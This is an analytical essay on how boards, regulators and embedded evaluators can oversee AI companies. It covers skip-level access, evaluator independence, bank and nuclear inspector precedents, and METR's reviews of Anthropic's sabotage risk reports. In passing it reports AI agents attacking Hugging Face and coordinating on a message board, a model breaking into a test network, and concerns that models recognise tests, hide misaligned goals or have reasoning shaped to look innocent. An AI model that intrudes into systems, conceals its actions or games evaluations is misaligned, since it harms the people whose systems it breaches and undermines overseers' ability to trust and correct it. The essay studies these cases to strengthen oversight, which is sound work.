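OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but apparently has no staff to read the test records for it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any oversight staff since then, and Christiano, who joined that month, is a director, not a staff member. The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, although OpenAI could easily disclose it.

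The committee can get help from OpenAI's employees, because the company's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the nonprofit borrow them free of charge. The company can't end this arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit could already ask for five of the company's engineers, who would know the systems and could start quickly. But OpenAI would still pay them and could dismiss them after they returned to their old teams. An engineer in that position might hesitate to write that a future boss had left out a result.

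The nonprofit would do better to hire its own technical staff. A team costing $5 million a year would take about 0.0025 per cent of the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company. The stake is in shares, not cash, but a nonprofit that can pay grantmaking staff can presumably pay five analysts. Its board may not want them, though, since most of the board's members also sit on the company's board.

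The memorandum lets the California Attorney General have major transactions reviewed by experts at the nonprofit's expense, which is a good model for paying experts. He chooses them and controls their work without needing money from the state budget. Extending that clause to serious incidents would have given his office technical help in July 2026.

### Who works for the regulators

Public bodies have to compete with AI labs for staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which no civil service will match.

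| | Staff | Pay | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £65,000 to £145,000 in advertised research jobs | Voluntary agreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A smaller team, begun with about $10 million in 2024 | Federal scales, which mostly stopped at $195,200 in 2025 | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | EU civil service scales | A legal power since August 2026 |

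The British institute has the strongest technical staff of the three. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the institute is a research body with no power to compel developers, and they could stop giving it models. The AI Office has the legal powers that the institute lacks, but many of its employees do non-technical work, such as drafting guidance. Appointing outside experts may be the quickest way for the office to gain technical expertise.

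Some researchers will accept lower pay to work in the public interest, but the lower pay makes it likely that they will later move, or hope to move, to a company they have tested. A waiting period before such moves would reduce the conflict of interest but make the jobs harder to fill.

### Evidence from banks

No one has studied whether independent technical staff make AI companies safer. The closest evidence comes from banks, where a chief risk officer tries to stop traders and lenders from taking risks that could ruin the business.

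Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored more than 70 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score was based on factors such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also had a lower risk of extreme losses in the following year.

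The risk officers may not have prevented the losses, because a cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the officers' effect from the board's caution statistically, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. Most of these officers were also senior executives, so the study is better evidence for giving internal critics high status than for having them work for the board.

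Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. This comparison is closer to the fourth test, though it has the same problem of cause and effect. Banks also have decades of data on loans that went bad, whereas an AI company's risk officer would have to judge some dangers that have never happened.

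### Depending on one's own experts

A lawyer who can't judge the engineers can't easily judge an analyst who criticises them either, so hiring staff may just move the lawyer's trust from one expert to another. Churchill's experience in 1942 supports this objection. Lindemann passed all four tests and was still badly wrong, and his closeness to Churchill probably made him harder to challenge.

Two sets of experts are safer than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose that management's team misses 30 per cent of serious problems and the overseer's staff also miss 30 per cent. Both will miss only 9 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 30 per cent if they always make the same ones. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because AI experts have trained at the same few companies and use similar tests. This is a reason to hire at least one person from another field,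 such as aviation safety or statistics.

The overseer also has to hear the two sides argue. In June 1943 Lindemann told a meeting of ministers and military chiefs that reports of a large German rocket were probably a hoax. Churchill asked R. V. Jones, a young intelligence officer and former student of Lindemann's, to answer him point by point. Jones had the better evidence, and in August British bombers attacked the research station at Peenemünde where the Germans were developing the V-2. Churchill had no more expertise in rockets than in estimating bomb damage, but this time someone in the room had the job of knowing the evidence and was willing to contradict Churchill's friend Lindemann.

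## Direct access to engineers, records and outside experts

R. V. Jones was far junior to the military chiefs at the meeting about the German rocket. He gave evidence there because Churchill had asked for him. The directors of an AI company would need skip-level access to hear from an engineer in the same way. Skip-level access is an overseer's right to speak to people below management without management choosing them or attending.

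Many boards visit offices and meet staff, but that isn't skip-level access if the chief executive picks the engineers and stays in the room. Skip-level access also differs from a dissent channel, which relies on employees to come forward. Because the overseer starts the conversation, it can reach someone who has seen something odd but doesn't think it worth a complaint. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 may have been in that position.

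It matters a great deal who chooses the staff a director speaks to. Suppose that 50 people work on a model's safety tests and five of them know about a serious problem. If a director picks ten names at random from the staff list, which takes no technical training, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one of the five is among them. If management picks the ten, the chance may be zero, even if management isn't trying to hide the problem, because it will naturally pick the senior people who usually give briefings.

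### People, records, systems and outside experts

Direct access can mean access to engineers, records, the model itself or outside experts, and a company can grant one while withholding the rest. At the imaginary company whose model broke into a test network in 18 per cent of attempts once it had better tools, the engineer who ran that test could tell a director why she tried it. The records would show the result and who received it. Someone with access to the model could run the test again, and an outside expert could judge whether real attackers have similar tools.

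OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But outsiders can't learn from testing a model whether the staff already ran a similar test and disliked the result.

Directors without technical training will learn the most by talking to people, who can explain things and answer follow-up questions. But people forget, and they may see only their own part of the work, so directors also need the records to check what people say.

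### Clemenceau's visits and Dana's telegrams

Clemenceau's repeated visits to the front in the winter of 1917–18 let him check whether the armies were following orders. Pétain had ordered them to hold their front line thinly and fight the main battle farther back, where German guns would do less damage. Many generals hated giving up French soil and were slow to comply. At the front, Clemenceau could see where the troops were, which he could not have learned by reading the order in Paris.

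The visits did not solve the problem. On the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris, General Denis Duchêne kept his men packed into the forward trenches, and Pétain let him. The Germans attacked there on 27 May 1918 and advanced about 12 miles in a day. Overseers with unrestricted access still have to decide where to go and what to look for.

In the spring of 1863, General Ulysses Grant was trying to capture Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, and officials in Washington were hearing rumours that he drank. Lincoln's war secretary, Edwin Stanton, sent Charles Dana, a former newspaper editor, to Grant's headquarters, officially to look into how the army paid its soldiers. Grant's officers guessed that Dana was there to report on Grant, but Grant welcomed him and told him his plans. Dana sent Stanton frequent telegrams in cipher, and his praise helped Grant keep his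 command. Managers who are doing a good job can therefore benefit from having an observer.

Dana then joined the army of General William Rosecrans in Tennessee. After its defeat at Chickamauga in September, he reported that Rosecrans was unfit to command and was preparing to retreat from Chattanooga. Rosecrans denied planning a retreat, but he lost his command in October. Historians still disagree about whether Dana treated him fairly. It is dangerous to rely as heavily on one person's impressions as Stanton did, even if that person is honest.

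Dana, a civilian, was useful because he lived at headquarters, talked to whomever he liked and wrote directly to Stanton in telegrams that neither general could edit.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

AI companies began to let outsiders work inside their offices in 2026. In the best-documented case, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the terms they worked under.

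On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed. It formally set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

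OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They needed it to search the agents' records, which were far too long for three people to read. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to catch. It had also taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The first visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. On the early visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They could then trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per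 cent of the relevant activity on the board, but that because of gaps in the transcripts they had records of only a bit over 90 per cent of it. They revised their report substantially after each return visit.

On their return visits, the investigators could ask for what the first answer had left out, as Churchill did in his second letter about VICTOR. But they had no right to return, and the investigation might have ended after two days if OpenAI had been less cooperative.

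The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. They could not get data directly from OpenAI's systems or run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether it had removed anything important. They reported one redaction about how the main model had been trained and used, and no other important redactions that they had not marked.

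Another exercise at OpenAI overlapped with this one. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors the company's agents. The researchers could see internal code and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a summary was made public. This time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

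### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

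Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators are to watch models during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. This is closer to Dana's job than anything a lab had offered before. But Anthropic also wrote that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so the announcement stated its intent without giving detailed terms.

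Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they had announced a joint group to help large companies adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. If Faculty found a serious problem with Claude, Accenture would have to tell clients about a flaw in a product it was helping them install. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation.

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard. Anthropic's best defence is that it does not intend to rely on Accenture alone. It said it would name more evaluators, and it was discussing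 some of the work with METR, which would cover its own costs.

Control over the evaluators' reports was still unsettled in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. Faculty, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic, seems to be one of the new firms. If so, it also has the least freedom to criticise Anthropic.

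### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table draws on press reports and the announcements quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

| Evaluator | Time | What it will examine | Which staff it may talk to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Staff OpenAI selects; it can ask for others | Two reports, after redaction |
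| METR | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Staff OpenAI approves beforehand | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

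These are useful projects. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and may find failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Transluce's second visit is to cover how test results affect decisions to release models, which is the kind of question a director would ask. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei proposed such checks as one of the main jobs for embedded evaluators.

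Apollo's terms for talking to OpenAI staff fall far short of skip-level access. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An unapproved engineer therefore could not discuss a concern in substance with Apollo before OpenAI knew about the contact.

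Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test, Apollo could look for the gap in the test records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

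This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, and readers would at least know that something was missing. But the request for confirmation might reveal who had talked, especially if Apollo had spoken to only a few people. The rule makes much less sense for a confidential report to directors, who could treat the engineer's account as unconfirmed and check it themselves.

Critics accuse OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that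 in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms quoted in the article come from the announcements.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

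The critics are right about the promise, because these evaluators can't message staff without the company's permission, as an employee could. OpenAI's reply explains why it might start with small projects but not why Altman offered more in September. Anthropic's promise sounds better, but Anthropic hasn't published terms as detailed as Apollo's, and the promise may have similar restrictions.

The new terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

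### Who receives the findings

Dana's telegrams went to Stanton, who could act on them. Embedded evaluators mostly report to the company they evaluate and then, after redaction, to the public. OpenAI received the 61-page report on its monitoring system, but there is no public sign that its safety committee did. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The public will get Apollo's two reports, but the announced terms don't entitle the committee or a regulator to the unredacted versions.

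Some of this information may reach directors anyway. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which provides for a board committee to receive an outside auditor's reports. The safety committee could also ask for the 61 pages, since it can require information from OpenAI's leadership. The EU's AI Office could probably demand them if it needed them to check compliance with the AI Act. Both know about the full report from the summary that METR and Redwood published, so overseers can learn what to ask for even from a heavily edited public report.

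*Not For Private Gain* argues that decisions about how to supervise an unreleased model, and how soon to resume testing it, fall within the one area where OpenAI's nonprofit kept complete control. If that is right, the people evaluating those decisions should report to the nonprofit's directors first. The directors could then read the evidence before management redacted it for publication, without exposing trade secrets to competitors.

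### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators who depend on a developer for money or future access have a reason to judge it leniently. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Apollo Research's published rules bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. But *About Apollo* also advertises Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents. If OpenAI bought Watcher, Apollo would be judging its own customer's monitoring. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

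Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar idea on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

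The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model is aligned. But the experiment is good evidence against letting a company both choose and pay its evaluator, as Anthropic did with Accenture.

### Inspectors who work on site

Banks and nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors for decades. Those inspectors work for the state, so they report to somebody who can act on their findings.

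The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. This is a precedent for giving inspectors employee-like access even at sites where a security breach could be disastrous. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The commission normally moves inspectors to another plant after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

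Inspectors can still misjudge what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not understood how serious it was. They were in much the same position as the OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May.

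Large American banks also have examiners on site. In early 2012 one federal regulator had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase, where a trading unit in London was running up losses that eventually reached $6.2 billion. US Senate investigators later found that the bank had left the unit's results out of its routine reports while the losses were growing. Even though the examiners worked on site, they depended on management to tell them where to look.

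The other danger is that overseers grow too familiar with the people they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it supervised banks. He found a culture of deference in which staff were afraid to speak up. Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding critical of the bank. The New York Fed denied dismissing her for that reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

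Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014) found better evidence about which examiners are lenient by studying American banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. Both inspected the same banks, so the difference probably came from the examiners. The study gives a reason to have a second evaluator take a turn, but it doesn't show that rotating individual inspectors makes them stricter.

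John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happens when banks are inspected less. In 1983 an American regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of the office's staff. The savings banks in that region then had fewer examinations, took more risks than those elsewhere, and failed more often. This suggests that inspectors do some good even though they miss a lot.

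### Security, candour and management's authority

Each person with access to a lab's secrets could leak them or have them stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by making evaluators work on site with company devices, which is a minor inconvenience for them.

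Two other precautions that Reuters describes would hinder evaluators more. One is to have lab employees watch them work. Engineers will say less to an evaluator if a colleague is listening, but an escort can protect source code without sitting in on interviews. The other is to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to notice that one lab has found a problem that the others should look for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single exercise in which METR examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

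Staff may also become less candid with everyone, including one another, if they think any conversation may end up in a public report or a lawsuit. This is a good reason not to give overseers all of a company's internal messages. An overseer could instead ask for the messages about one incident, which would have been enough to find the May sighting of the message board.

Managers also have a fair complaint when directors go around them. An engineer who hears from a director that a test looks weak may take this as an order to fix it and drop something more urgent. Executives may stop raising half-formed worries if they expect a director to check each one with their staff. The usual remedy is for the director to ask questions without giving instructions, and for the board to let management respond before it decides anything. This takes little time, since ten half-hour conversations a quarter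 would use five hours of engineers' time, plus some preparation.

### What a minimum access right would contain

A safety committee without technical training could do a lot with a right to:

- talk privately to any employee or contractor who works on training, testing or security, choosing the names itself;
- read the test register, the original results and the incident records, along with internal messages about any incident it names;
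- have a qualified person run a test again on the actual model, including one the company uses only internally;
- bring in an outside expert of its own choice, whom the company can reject only for a specific security reason or conflict of interest;
- receive that expert's findings in full when management does, with redaction only for the public version;
- return with more questions until the committee is satisfied.

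The right of access would have to protect employees from punishment for answering questions, or few of them would say much. It would not need to include the model's weights, customers' data or a permanent desk in the office. The company could require the people given access to use its devices and keep what they learn confidential.

OpenAI's nonprofit may not need a new agreement to get most of this access. Its own board settles disputes over what counts as reasonable access under the memorandum with California, so the board could adopt this list as its definition.

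## Red teams that argue against a decision

Outsiders who get access to an AI company usually use it to test the company's models. Much of this testing is called red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Campos and colleagues recommend an open-ended version in which testers also look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance.

Armies also use the term "red team" for a group assigned to argue against a proposed decision. This kind of group, a decision red team, reads the plan and looks for assumptions that may be false, evidence that doesn't support the conclusion, and options the planners rejected too quickly. Its members may never work with the model, because they are examining the reasons for using it.

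### A model that passes and a plan that fails

Suppose testers at the imaginary company spend two weeks trying to get its model to break into a network, and the safeguards stop every attempt. Management then proposes to let 5,000 employees use the model. It gives three reasons: the safeguards held, software monitors what the model does, and the security team can switch it off within an hour.

A decision red team reads the proposal and finds that the testers used the customers' version, while employees will get one with fewer safeguards. The monitoring covers only customers, and the one-hour figure comes from a drill on a weekday afternoon. The testers did their job well and the model passed, but they tested a different situation from the one management is proposing. OpenAI had a similar gap in July 2026, when its reasoning monitors were not running on the cyber evaluations.

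The opposite can happen too. A model that fails every test may still be reasonable to study on computers with no outside connection.

### Military doctrine

The British Ministry of Defence published a *Red Teaming Guide* in 2013 and a revised *Red Teaming Handbook* in 2021. In the guide, the red team first checks the plan's evidence and assumptions, then looks for alternatives, and finally challenges the plan as a whole. The team should start early, because planners who have finished a plan will defend it. It also needs the support of the leader who asked for it.

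The US Army opened a school for red teams at Fort Leavenworth in 2004. Several of the exercises it taught stop senior people from silencing junior ones. In one, everybody writes an idea on an unsigned card. For five rounds, the group swaps the cards and scores each from one to five, so an idea can receive up to 25 points before anyone knows who wrote it. A board could do this with objections to a release in about ten minutes.

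In both countries the red team advises and the commander decides, as in Cohen's dialogue.

### Israel's devil's advocates

Israeli military intelligence misread Egypt's intentions before the surprise attack of October 1973. In 1974, after an official inquiry, it set up a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, comes from an Aramaic saying that Al Majalla translates as "the opposite turned out to be true". The department had a level of access to decision-makers that few critics inside a company have. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that its officers were experienced and respected and that their papers went directly to the main decision-makers.

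The IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit had shrunk to a handful of staff by 2023, according to The Cipher Brief. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, relaying a Channel 12 report, says the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October that the group could soon start a confrontation. The head sent two of these warnings in writing to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government, who did not change course.

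A warning of a confrontation is much less specific than a warning of an invasion. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army's own investigators concluded that the main failure, at every level, was not considering that Hamas might try a mass invasion. Hamas had nearly launched one on three occasions since April 2022, but Israeli intelligence learned of this only during the war. A unit that criticises its colleagues' interpretation of the evidence can't easily make up for evidence that they all lack.

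*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), a study of the attack, argues that civilian leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. The leaders also knew that the unit's job was to disagree, which may have made its papers easy to dismiss. But warnings from people who didn't have that job fared no better. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a sergeant who warned senior officers by email that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel said the sergeant's warnings sounded "imaginary".

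To judge the unit fairly, we would also need to know how often it had warned of attacks that never came.

### Why people discount an assigned critic

When a critic is assigned to object to every plan, listeners learn nothing from the mere fact that the critic objected. Suppose that 20 of 100 plans are seriously flawed. The assigned critic objects to all 100, so a plan the critic objects to still has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed. A colleague who objects only when worried might object to 12 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones, so a plan that colleague objects to has a 12 in 20, or 60 per cent, chance of being flawed. Listeners therefore have a reason to take the colleague more seriously before hearing either argument. They can still learn from the assigned critic, but only by examining what the critic says.

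Experiments suggest that people respond differently to a sincere dissenter than to a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the advocate's role, varying what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three, even the advocate whose real opinion matched the assigned one. Related work by Nemeth's group suggested that listening to a devil's advocate can lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

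Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and watched which information they asked for before deciding. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

An assigned critic seems better than none. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that people generally made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticised. Many of these experiments used students working on business problems, so they are weak evidence about a board with billions of dollars at stake.

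Red teams should recruit people who already doubt the plan, and should be free to conclude that a plan is sound. Their objections will carry more weight if they sometimes do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing to a decision red team at an AI company. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that two Claude models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations and published it with an internal review and METR's review. METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in 2026.

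| METR's review | What Anthropic argued | METR's main objection | Did METR accept the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little risk of sabotage | Opus 4 could be doing misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious | Yes |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 poses very little risk of sabotage | The model might recognise tests, which would make good results less reassuring, and there was little evidence about the limits of its abilities | Yes, partly because weeks of public use had gone well |
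| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | A staff survey could not support the claim | Yes, but because of evidence from outside the report |

For the first review, METR received unredacted drafts, the internal critics' draft, sample data from Anthropic's tests and answers to its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR listed the assumptions its judgment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent, since such pressure would make the reasoning poor evidence of what the model was doing. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its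 report.

This is very close to what Churchill did with the VICTOR figures. METR got a written answer, asked what it was based on, and the answer changed.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, but one interview is weak evidence.

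By the final version, METR listed three significant issues, down from six, and nine minor ones, down from 17, mostly because Anthropic had improved its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) went further and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's own tests, and METR marked its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain".

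### Sixteen answers to a survey

The staff survey is the most useful case for a director without technical training. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of unaided research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how little this established. Of the 16, three had first said that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then gave the reassuring answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

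The survey was also too crude. Its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic told staff in the survey's opening line that it would use the results to help rule a higher risk level in or out.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The five respondents may have misread the question. But a lawyer could have found all of these problems by asking for the blank form and the original answers.

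### Whether a decision changed

METR's reviews changed what Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic suggested steps to put less pressure on the written reasoning of future models. None of the three reviews records a change in a decision to train or deploy a model. The models under review were already in use, so the reviews could hardly have changed those decisions for them.

The timing also affected METR's conclusions. METR wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report on automated research, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. If METR had reported to the board a week before the release, it would presumably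 have said that Anthropic had not shown the risk was very low.

METR was not fully independent either. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews. It did not, and the only redaction reworded one minor point to protect confidential details. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact text but not veto publication. It gave the companies that participated in its 2026 industry-wide report no right to approve the text.

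Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had no outside review of this kind, but the blogger Mowshowitz reviewed it uninvited in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued partly that it would notice a badly misaligned model. Mowshowitz replies that the company had failed to notice its models breaking into real organisations' systems until OpenAI's disclosures prompted a search. He also points out that ruling out eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe does not rule out a ninth. He needed no access to the model to make either objection, because both concern Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic has no obligation to answer him.

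### A red team for the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has some parts of a board's red team. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information. As of the August report, the Trust had not requested a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

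The weakness is that reviewers' criticism can arrive five weeks after the decision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report and any plans that depend on it, and only then send it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see a report, and may later require it.

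A safety committee could set up a red team that reports earlier:

- The committee appoints three to five people and pays them from its own budget. They might include a member of its technical staff, an outside specialist and an employee who doubts the plan. Management can object to a conflict of interest but doesn't choose anyone.
- The team reads the safety case, the original test results, the incident records, the options management rejected and any criticism from inside the company.
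- It starts while management is still planning, and reports to the committee at least a week before an ordinary decision.
- It makes no more than five objections, grades each by whether it could change the decision, and names the evidence that would settle it. It also gives an overall verdict, which can be that the plan is sound.
- Management answers every serious objection in writing. It can change the plan, supply the evidence, or accept the risk in the name of a particular executive.

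The committee then decides with both documents in front of it. Israel's unit could write to anyone, but its readers seem to have had no duty to answer, so they could put the paper aside. A written answer can still be bad, so the committee would have to read it as critically as Churchill read Brooke's letter, asking the same kind of checkable questions.

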